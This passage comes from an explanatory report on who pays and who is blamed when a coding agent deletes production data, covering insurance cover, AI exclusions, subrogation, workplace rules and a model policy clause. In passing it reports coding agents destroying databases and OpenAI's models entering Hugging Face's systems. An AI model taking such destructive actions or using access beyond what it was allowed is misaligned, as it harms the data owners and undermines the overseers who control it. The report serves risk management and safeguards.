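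If the company lost the $200,000 in sales evenly over 48 hours, it lost $150,000 of that after the waiting period. Insurers pay for lost profit and continuing costs, not for all lost sales. If the company avoided costs equal to 20% of the $150,000 in sales, its insured income loss is $120,000. Adding the $150,000 for restoring the data and subtracting the excess gives $245,000, or about 41% of the $600,000.

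The insurer would probably not cover the $250,000 in credits. Beazley's guidance excludes service credits from extra expense, and its definition of damages excludes fee refunds and customer incentives. Chubb excludes liability that exists only because of a contract.

The payment could be smaller still if the policy has a sublimit, a lower maximum for one kind of loss. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim. At the same proportion, a $1 million policy would pay $100,000.

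Under Chubb's policy, the insurer also pays proportionally less if the company innocently gave an incomplete picture of its risks when it bought the policy and the insurer would have charged more had it known about them all. If the premium was $20,000 and should have been $25,000, the insurer would pay 80%, or $196,000 instead of $245,000. A company that lets coding agents run without approval should therefore tell the insurer when it buys the policy.

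### Other policies

Technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance covers customers' claims over faulty technology services, even if no attacker was involved. A policy form from Beazley (2016) covers negligent mistakes and "unintentional breach of contract" in providing such services. E&O insurance is probably the best policy for the hotel's claim, particularly because Chubb's cyber policy excludes claims arising from products that the company sells or licenses. But it would not pay to restore the company's own database, and many E&O policies exclude refunds and credits.

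General liability insurance covers injuries to other people and damage to their property. The standard American form does not treat electronic data as tangible property and excludes liability for its loss, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Electronic Data Liability Coverage Form* (2015). An ordinary general liability policy would therefore not cover the deletion, whether or not an attacker was involved. Insurers sell a separate form for that liability.

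Directors and officers (D&O) insurance covers claims against managers over how they ran the company. If investors sued the executives who approved the settings in variant B, the policy might pay for their defence, but it would not pay for the lost data.

| Policy | Covers an accident by the company's own tool? | Part of the loss it might pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, covering human error or system failure | Often | Data restoration and lost income |
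| Cyber, requiring a security breach | Usually not; arguable in variants C and D | The same, if the claim succeeds |
| Technology E&O | Yes, if a customer claims | The hotel's damages and legal costs |
| General liability | No, for lost data | None |
| D&O | Only claims against managers | Their defence and damages |

### AI exclusions

Until recently, policies often covered AI losses without mentioning AI, because nothing excluded them. In January 2026, ISO, the part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. They remove cover for harm "arising out of" generative AI (text reproduced in PropertyCasualty360, 2025). Their definition of generative AI covers a system that is trained on data and can create content, including code, which describes the model in a coding agent.

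One form (CG 40 47) excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation. Another (CG 40 48) excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third (CG 35 08) applies to separate cover for products and completed work. These exclusions change little for a deleted database, which general liability insurance did not cover anyway. They would matter if the deletion shut down a cold store and spoiled a customer's food.

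Broader exclusions are more dangerous to the company. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies that could defeat the hotel's claim under an E&O policy. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes another that applies to claims "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI. Read literally, that could exclude a claim over an employee's mistake merely because the employee had asked a chatbot for advice. Jones Day, which represents policyholders, notes in *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026) that American courts generally interpret exclusions narrowly.

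It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage, but insurers may not use every exclusion that regulators approve. Verisk's vice president of liability did not know how many insurers had adopted the ISO forms, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

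Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their existing cover instead of excluding AI. But some may not count an AI agent's costly decision as a cyber event if the agent worked as designed, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), which draws on Reuters interviews. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some UK insurers now expressly include AI in their main business policies.

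### New AI policies and the missing claims

Some insurers sell separate cover for the risks that others exclude. In November 2026, Cowbell announced a liability policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). It is meant to cover cases that ordinary cyber and general liability policies leave out (Rosanes, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, 2026). The start-up AIUC links its insurance for AI agents to its own safety standard, AIUC-1 (Fortune, 2025).

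A buyer should check whose losses such a policy covers. Armilla's policy for chatbot errors, sold through the Lloyd's market in London, pays legal fees and compensation when somebody sues the insured company (The Decoder's *Lloyd’s insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies*). It pays only if the chatbot performed far below expectations. Such cover could help with the hotel's claim but not the $150,000 restoration bill.

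No insurer appears to have publicly paid or refused a claim over a coding agent's deletion. Such claims may exist, since insurers and their customers usually settle in private. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had losses linked to AI, but those losses include far more than deletions (Insurance Business, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). Insurers are still changing the new policy wording, and until courts interpret it, neither they nor their customers can be sure what it covers. An executive at the cyber insurance firm Resilience told Claims Journal that many insurers had "tapped their brakes" after OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems (*As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply*, 2026).

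### Subrogation

An insurer that has paid a claim can usually take over the company's right to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, which is called subrogation. The insurer gets no better rights than the company had. If it paid $245,000 and the vendor's contract caps liability at $24,000, it can recover at most $24,000 from the vendor under that contract. It may prefer to pursue a party whose liability isn't capped, such as the model developer, but it would then face the same difficulties in tort as the company.

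The company can lose cover by settling too early. Chubb's policy forbids the policyholder to give up or settle a claim against someone else without the insurer's written consent. If the vendor offers a refund in return for a promise not to sue, the company should ask its insurer before accepting.

An insurer can rarely recover its payout from the developer. Chubb's policy insures employees while they act on the company's behalf, and American courts generally do not let an insurer sue someone it insures over a loss the policy covers. A developer who used a forbidden tool to do assigned work would probably still be acting on the company's behalf, but a developer who deliberately destroyed the database would not.

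Even where the policy does not protect the developer, the employment-law limits on the company's own claim apply to the insurer too.

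## Workplace rules for coding agents

An employer can settle some questions of responsibility before an accident by writing down what its staff may let a coding agent do. Companies often keep such rules internal, and most published examples come from governments, universities and open-source projects.

### Who answers for the coding agent's work

The most common rule holds a human responsible for whatever the software produces. The University of Cambridge's *Generative AI Usage Policy*, which covers developers in the university's IT department, treats the person who ran the coding agent as the person submitting the work. They must review it before asking a colleague to do so, and they are "fully responsible" for its quality.

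The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit their code. Only a human can certify this. The *AI Tool Use Policy* of LLVM, a project that makes tools for building software, always treats the human contributor as the author. The software company Assemblysoft also expects the responsible engineer to be able to explain why the code is correct.

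Two British government documents differ on whether one person or a group should be held responsible. The UK Government's *AI Insights*, guidance for government developers, tells the programmer to take "sole responsibility" for any changes. The Home Office's *SEGAS-00020 Use AI*, a standard from March 2026, leaves full accountability with the human team. A Home Office manager would therefore find it harder to blame one developer for a failure.

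These rules rely on developers reviewing the agent's work, so they suit code better than commands. A command that deletes something leaves the developer nothing to review except, perhaps, an approval request. LLVM addresses this more directly by banning AI agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, with one exception for a program that maintains some of its build files.

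Other rules call for each AI agent to have an owner, regardless of its task. Singapore's framework advises companies to tie every agent to a human user or department that authorises its actions, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle*, part of a technical standard for the Australian government, requires agencies to assign responsibility for their agents. When a developer runs a coding agent on a laptop, the user and the owner are normally the same person. Naming an owner matters more for an agent that runs every night, because the employee who set it up may have left.

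### Tools, production access and reporting

Cambridge approves two tools for writing project code, Claude Code and GitLab Duo, and only through university accounts. It bans personal accounts because they have no enterprise contract and therefore no legal guarantees about data. The Home Office also limits its developers to approved tools.

Bans of this kind are hard to enforce. The UK Government guidance warns senior officials that prohibiting or delaying coding assistants can lead staff to use them without permission. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports a survey of American and British employees in which 49% said they used AI tools their employer had not approved. The survey was for BlackFog, which sells protection against data leaks and so benefits from such a figure, but variant D would be unusual only if the figure were very wrong.

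The UK Government guidance calls direct access to production systems an unacceptable risk and calls for at least one colleague to review changes to the main version of the code. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, recommends that a human approve high-stakes actions. CyberScoop points out that under this guidance, the system's designers, not the AI agent, decide which actions are high-stakes.

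Cambridge's rule is stricter because it bars the coding agent from having any credential within reach that can read or change production, whether in a file, a password manager or an open session. If a developer has signed in to production, switching to a test project isn't enough, because the saved credentials remain on the laptop and the agent could switch back. The developer has to revoke the session, or run the agent with a separate configuration or in a sandbox that has never held those credentials. A test database restored from production counts as production if it holds personal or confidential data.

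This rule would have saved the database in variants A, B and C if everyone had followed it. But it depends heavily on individual developers checking their own laptops before they start an agent, and it fails if they forget a single session.

If a real secret is exposed to a coding agent, Cambridge staff must replace it immediately and report a security incident. The Home Office requires teams to plan how they will detect AI failures and recover from them. Neither organisation promises that a person who reports a mistake will escape blame. Kilo's *Accountability & Provenance*, a guide from a company that sells a coding agent, advises teams to treat an AI incident like any other by fixing the problem first and then reviewing the AI's part in it.

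Many software companies hold "blameless" reviews, in which staff discuss how the system allowed a mistake instead of who should be punished for it. Aviation has a more formal version, in which an American pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. Companies have a particular reason to take this approach with coding agents, because a developer who expects to be fired has a motive to delete the session file.

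### What Amazon changed

After Kiro interrupted Cost Explorer in December 2025, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack noted that the company did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether it meant access by an AI agent. The second point matters because a colleague who approves an engineer's access to production for the afternoon has not reviewed any of the commands a coding agent will run there.

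More changes followed the outages in Amazon's online shop in March 2026, but the company disputes part of what newspapers reported. Rogelberg (2026) relays in *‘Proceed with caution’* a Financial Times report about an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's e-commerce services. He reportedly planned to require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. Amazon told Fortune that there was no such requirement, and in a public statement it denied introducing new approval rules for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code.

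Amazon also introduced temporary rules that did not single out AI. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes internal documents covering about 335 of the company's most important retail systems. For 90 days, engineers had to obtain extra approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that two reviews were required. One of the outages had reportedly led to the loss of 6.3 million orders.

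Both accounts may be largely true. Treadwell could have proposed a rule about AI-assisted changes that the company never adopted, while stricter rules applied to all critical changes, regardless of how engineers made them.

The broader rule is also better because engineers may not know or admit how much of a change came from an AI tool, but they do know whether a system handles payments. A rule limited to AI-written code would also have missed the one incident that Amazon linked to AI, in which an engineer followed bad advice from a tool.

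Requiring senior sign-off also adds to senior developers' work. In a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, nearly 30% of them said that fixing AI output used up most of the time they had saved (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). If senior developers must also approve every junior colleague's changes, they may start clicking "approve" as automatically as everyone else.

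### What a policy does in law

A workplace policy affects several of the legal questions that arise when a coding agent deletes data. It is evidence of what the employer permitted. In English criminal law, it can put data off limits even if the employee's login still works, though American law is unsettled on this. In both countries, it does little to protect the company from claims by outsiders.

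American courts often let a claimant use a company's own policies as evidence of what reasonable care required. Breaking an internal rule is not automatically negligent, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does. But if the policy required a second person for production changes and nobody consulted one, the hotel that lost its bookings has a simple argument to put to a jury.

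If a company wrote nothing down for that reason, it would have more trouble proving under the GDPR that its security was adequate, and more trouble justifying discipline.

An employer can normally discipline an employee for breaking a rule only if the employee knew about it. A UK tribunal would ask whether the rule was clear and whether the company had told staff what could happen if they broke it. In Germany, an elected works council usually has to agree before an employer introduces software that can monitor staff, which could include central logs of coding sessions.

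Promises in a policy can bind the employer too. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a staff manual's promise to dismiss people only for good cause could be enforceable unless the manual prominently stated otherwise. Courts in several other states take a similar view. A company that promises not to punish employees who honestly report mistakes may therefore have to keep that promise, even if it could otherwise dismiss them at will.

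No policy can make the developer pay more than employment law allows. California's Labor Code voids any agreement in which an employee gives up the protection of § 2802, and German employers cannot contract out of the courts' scale of fault to an employee's disadvantage.

A rule that nobody enforces can be worse for the employer than no rule. It can make a dismissal look arbitrary, and it could help the hotel prove that the company recognised the danger and ignored it.

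#### How a written rule changes variants B and D

Suppose that in variant B a policy had forbidden administrator roles for coding agents and required a second person's approval in production. The manager who chose the settings would have broken that policy and would be the obvious person to discipline. The hotel would also find it easier to prove carelessness.

If the policy said only that staff are responsible for what their coding agents do, the company could cite it against the developer, but would still have to explain what the developer should have done differently, given that no approval request appeared. If there were no policy, the settings would be the best evidence of what the company allowed.

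In variant D, the stated reason for banning personal subscriptions can matter as much as the ban. Cambridge's reason is the lack of guarantees about data, which has nothing to do with deletions. The employer would be in a stronger position if the policy connected the ban to the loss, for example by saying "Use only company accounts, because personal plans may run commands that ours would stop."

### The moral crumple zone

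The rule "You own what your agent does" is easy to remember, but it can make the employee what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, and blaming the operator similarly protects the reputations of the technical system and its designers.

One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and the pilots responded badly. Much of the attention went to their errors, although years of relying on automation had given them little practice in flying by hand at that altitude.

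Criminal law can produce a similar result. In 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge Uber but did charge the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, having apparently been streaming a television programme, but people are known to be bad at watching a machine for hours when it rarely needs help.

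Anthropic's test of dangerous commands suggests that approving a coding agent's commands is a task of the same kind. The developer in the example did not choose the permissions, design the approval screen or decide that the cloud host would delete data immediately. If the company holds the developer responsible for all the damage, the people who made those choices have less reason to change them.

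The objection is much weaker when the user built the system. Nolan describes an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, who was updating a website with Claude Code when a setup mistake on his new laptop led the automation to destroy the live site and its database. He recovered the data with help from AWS. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish. It is reasonable for him to accept the blame because he controlled whether those checks stayed in place.

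#### Why rules name a person anyway

Defenders of the ownership rule reply that nobody takes care of something that belongs to everyone. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this in 1996 as the problem of "many hands", in which many people contribute to a computer system and each can honestly say that a failure was not theirs. MentorCruise's *The AI Usage Policy for Engineering Teams* draws on Nissenbaum's article and proposes a test. If a policy is good, a team can take a change it merged last week and name exactly one person who is accountable if the change turns out to be wrong.

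An experiment gives this reply some support. Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group asked 1,261 human resources and finance managers to review documents containing deliberate errors. They told each manager that the documents came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex.

Calling an AI agent an employee rather than a tool made little difference for most managers, except among the roughly 23% whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational charts. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) reports that managers in this group who believed they were checking an AI employee's work caught about 16% fewer errors than those who believed a tool had produced it. They were also more likely to ask someone else to check the work, and they placed more of the responsibility on the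 AI, according to Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* One manager told the researchers that when their company's AI agent, Kevin, gets something wrong, colleagues ask why Kevin did it.

Wiles concludes that every AI agent should have a human owner who answers for what it does wrong. That is sensible advice, but the experiment did not test it, because no group of managers worked under a rule naming an owner. The main result also comes from a small group, about 190 people divided among three labels if 23% of the 813 usable responses came from such organisations. They had 20 minutes to check job descriptions and budgets, and nothing irreversible depended on the result.

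A 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues lends some support to Elish's concern. Participants judged invented fatal accidents involving cars under the shared control of a human and a machine. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, they blamed the machine less. An approved deletion often involves two errors, a bad command from the agent and a careless approval by the developer, so the developer's colleagues may well judge the developer more harshly than the tool. But people judging an invented car crash may not react like a manager who has to explain a real outage.

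The two positions are compatible if a company holds named people responsible for individual decisions instead of for the outcome. Someone should answer for the developer's instruction, someone for the role the coding agent used, and someone for the backups, though these may be different people.

### How many companies have assigned responsibility

Surveys give only indirect evidence of how many companies have done this. Stojan's article, which VentureBeat labels as contributor content, collects figures from several vendors. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* reports a much larger survey by Deloitte on AI and decision-making.

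| Survey | Sample and date | Sponsor | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkose Labs | 300 enterprise leaders, February 2026 | Arkose Labs, a security vendor | 26% were very confident they could prove that an AI agent had caused an incident |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Several surveys with different methods, collected in June 2026 | Various vendors | 43% used shared service accounts for AI agents; 31% let agents work under a person's identity |
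| Wiles and colleagues | 1,261 managers in HR and finance, published in July 2026 | Boston University and Boston Consulting Group | 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its charts |
| Deloitte | More than 9,000 leaders in 89 countries, 2026 | Deloitte, with Oxford Economics | 5% thought they were leading on AI and decision-making |

These figures don't measure the share of companies that have named an owner for each AI agent. A company could name owners and still let its agents share an account. Listing an agent on a chart can even lead staff to treat the software as responsible instead of its owner. The Home Office avoids this by classing AI systems as tools, not team members.

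The Cloud Security Alliance's figures are the most relevant because they concern agents working under a person's identity, as in the example. They may be unreliable, since the alliance describes its note as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed. Still, they suggest that many companies would have trouble tracing a deletion to an owner even if a policy named one.

### A model clause

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk, but they do not supply the wording. The clause below divides the duties among the employee, the manager and the platform team, which runs the company's accounts, permissions and backups.

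| Who | Duty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Use only approved coding agents, through a company account. Personal plans may run commands that ours would stop. | The company can control the settings and keep the records. The stated reason connects the ban to the damage. |
| Employee | Tell the coding agent which systems it may change. Read every request marked "destructive" before answering it. | A person can give proper attention to a few marked requests, but not to sixty routine ones. |
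| Employee | Report unexpected deletions or use of credentials at once, and keep the session file. We do not discipline people for honest mistakes that they report promptly. | Early reports make recovery easier, and people who feel safe have less reason to destroy evidence. |
| Manager | Name an owner for every coding agent that runs on a schedule, and a new one before that person leaves. | Otherwise nobody may notice what an unattended job can still reach. |
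| Manager | Allow time for review. Record in writing any decision to remove an approval or widen a role. | Staff can't review work they have no time to read. In variant B, the record would show who made the decision. |
| Platform team | Keep production credentials out of coding agents' reach. Require a second person to approve each production change. | One technical limit protects everyone, including a developer who misreads a request. |
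| Platform team | Keep backups that no coding agent can delete, and test restoring them. | A backup limits the loss whoever caused it. |
| Everyone | You answer for your own duties under this clause, not for settings that someone else chose. | This prevents the person at the keyboard from becoming the moral crumple zone. |

The two technical duties matter most. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), a security research firm's analysis of the PocketOS deletion, recommends deciding on the most destructive action each AI agent may take without approval and enforcing that limit through access controls as well as policy. A written rule that a coding agent must not touch production works only if the people and software it covers follow it.

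Under this clause, the developer in variant A would answer for approving a request that had a clear warning, and the platform team would answer for leaving production accessible. In variant B, the manager would answer for removing the approvals. In variant C, the platform team would have to explain the stray token, and in variant D, the developer would have to explain the personal subscription.

A start-up with three engineers may have no separate platform team, and one person may handle all these duties. The start-up can still keep a backup that the coding agent cannot access and ask a second engineer to approve production changes.
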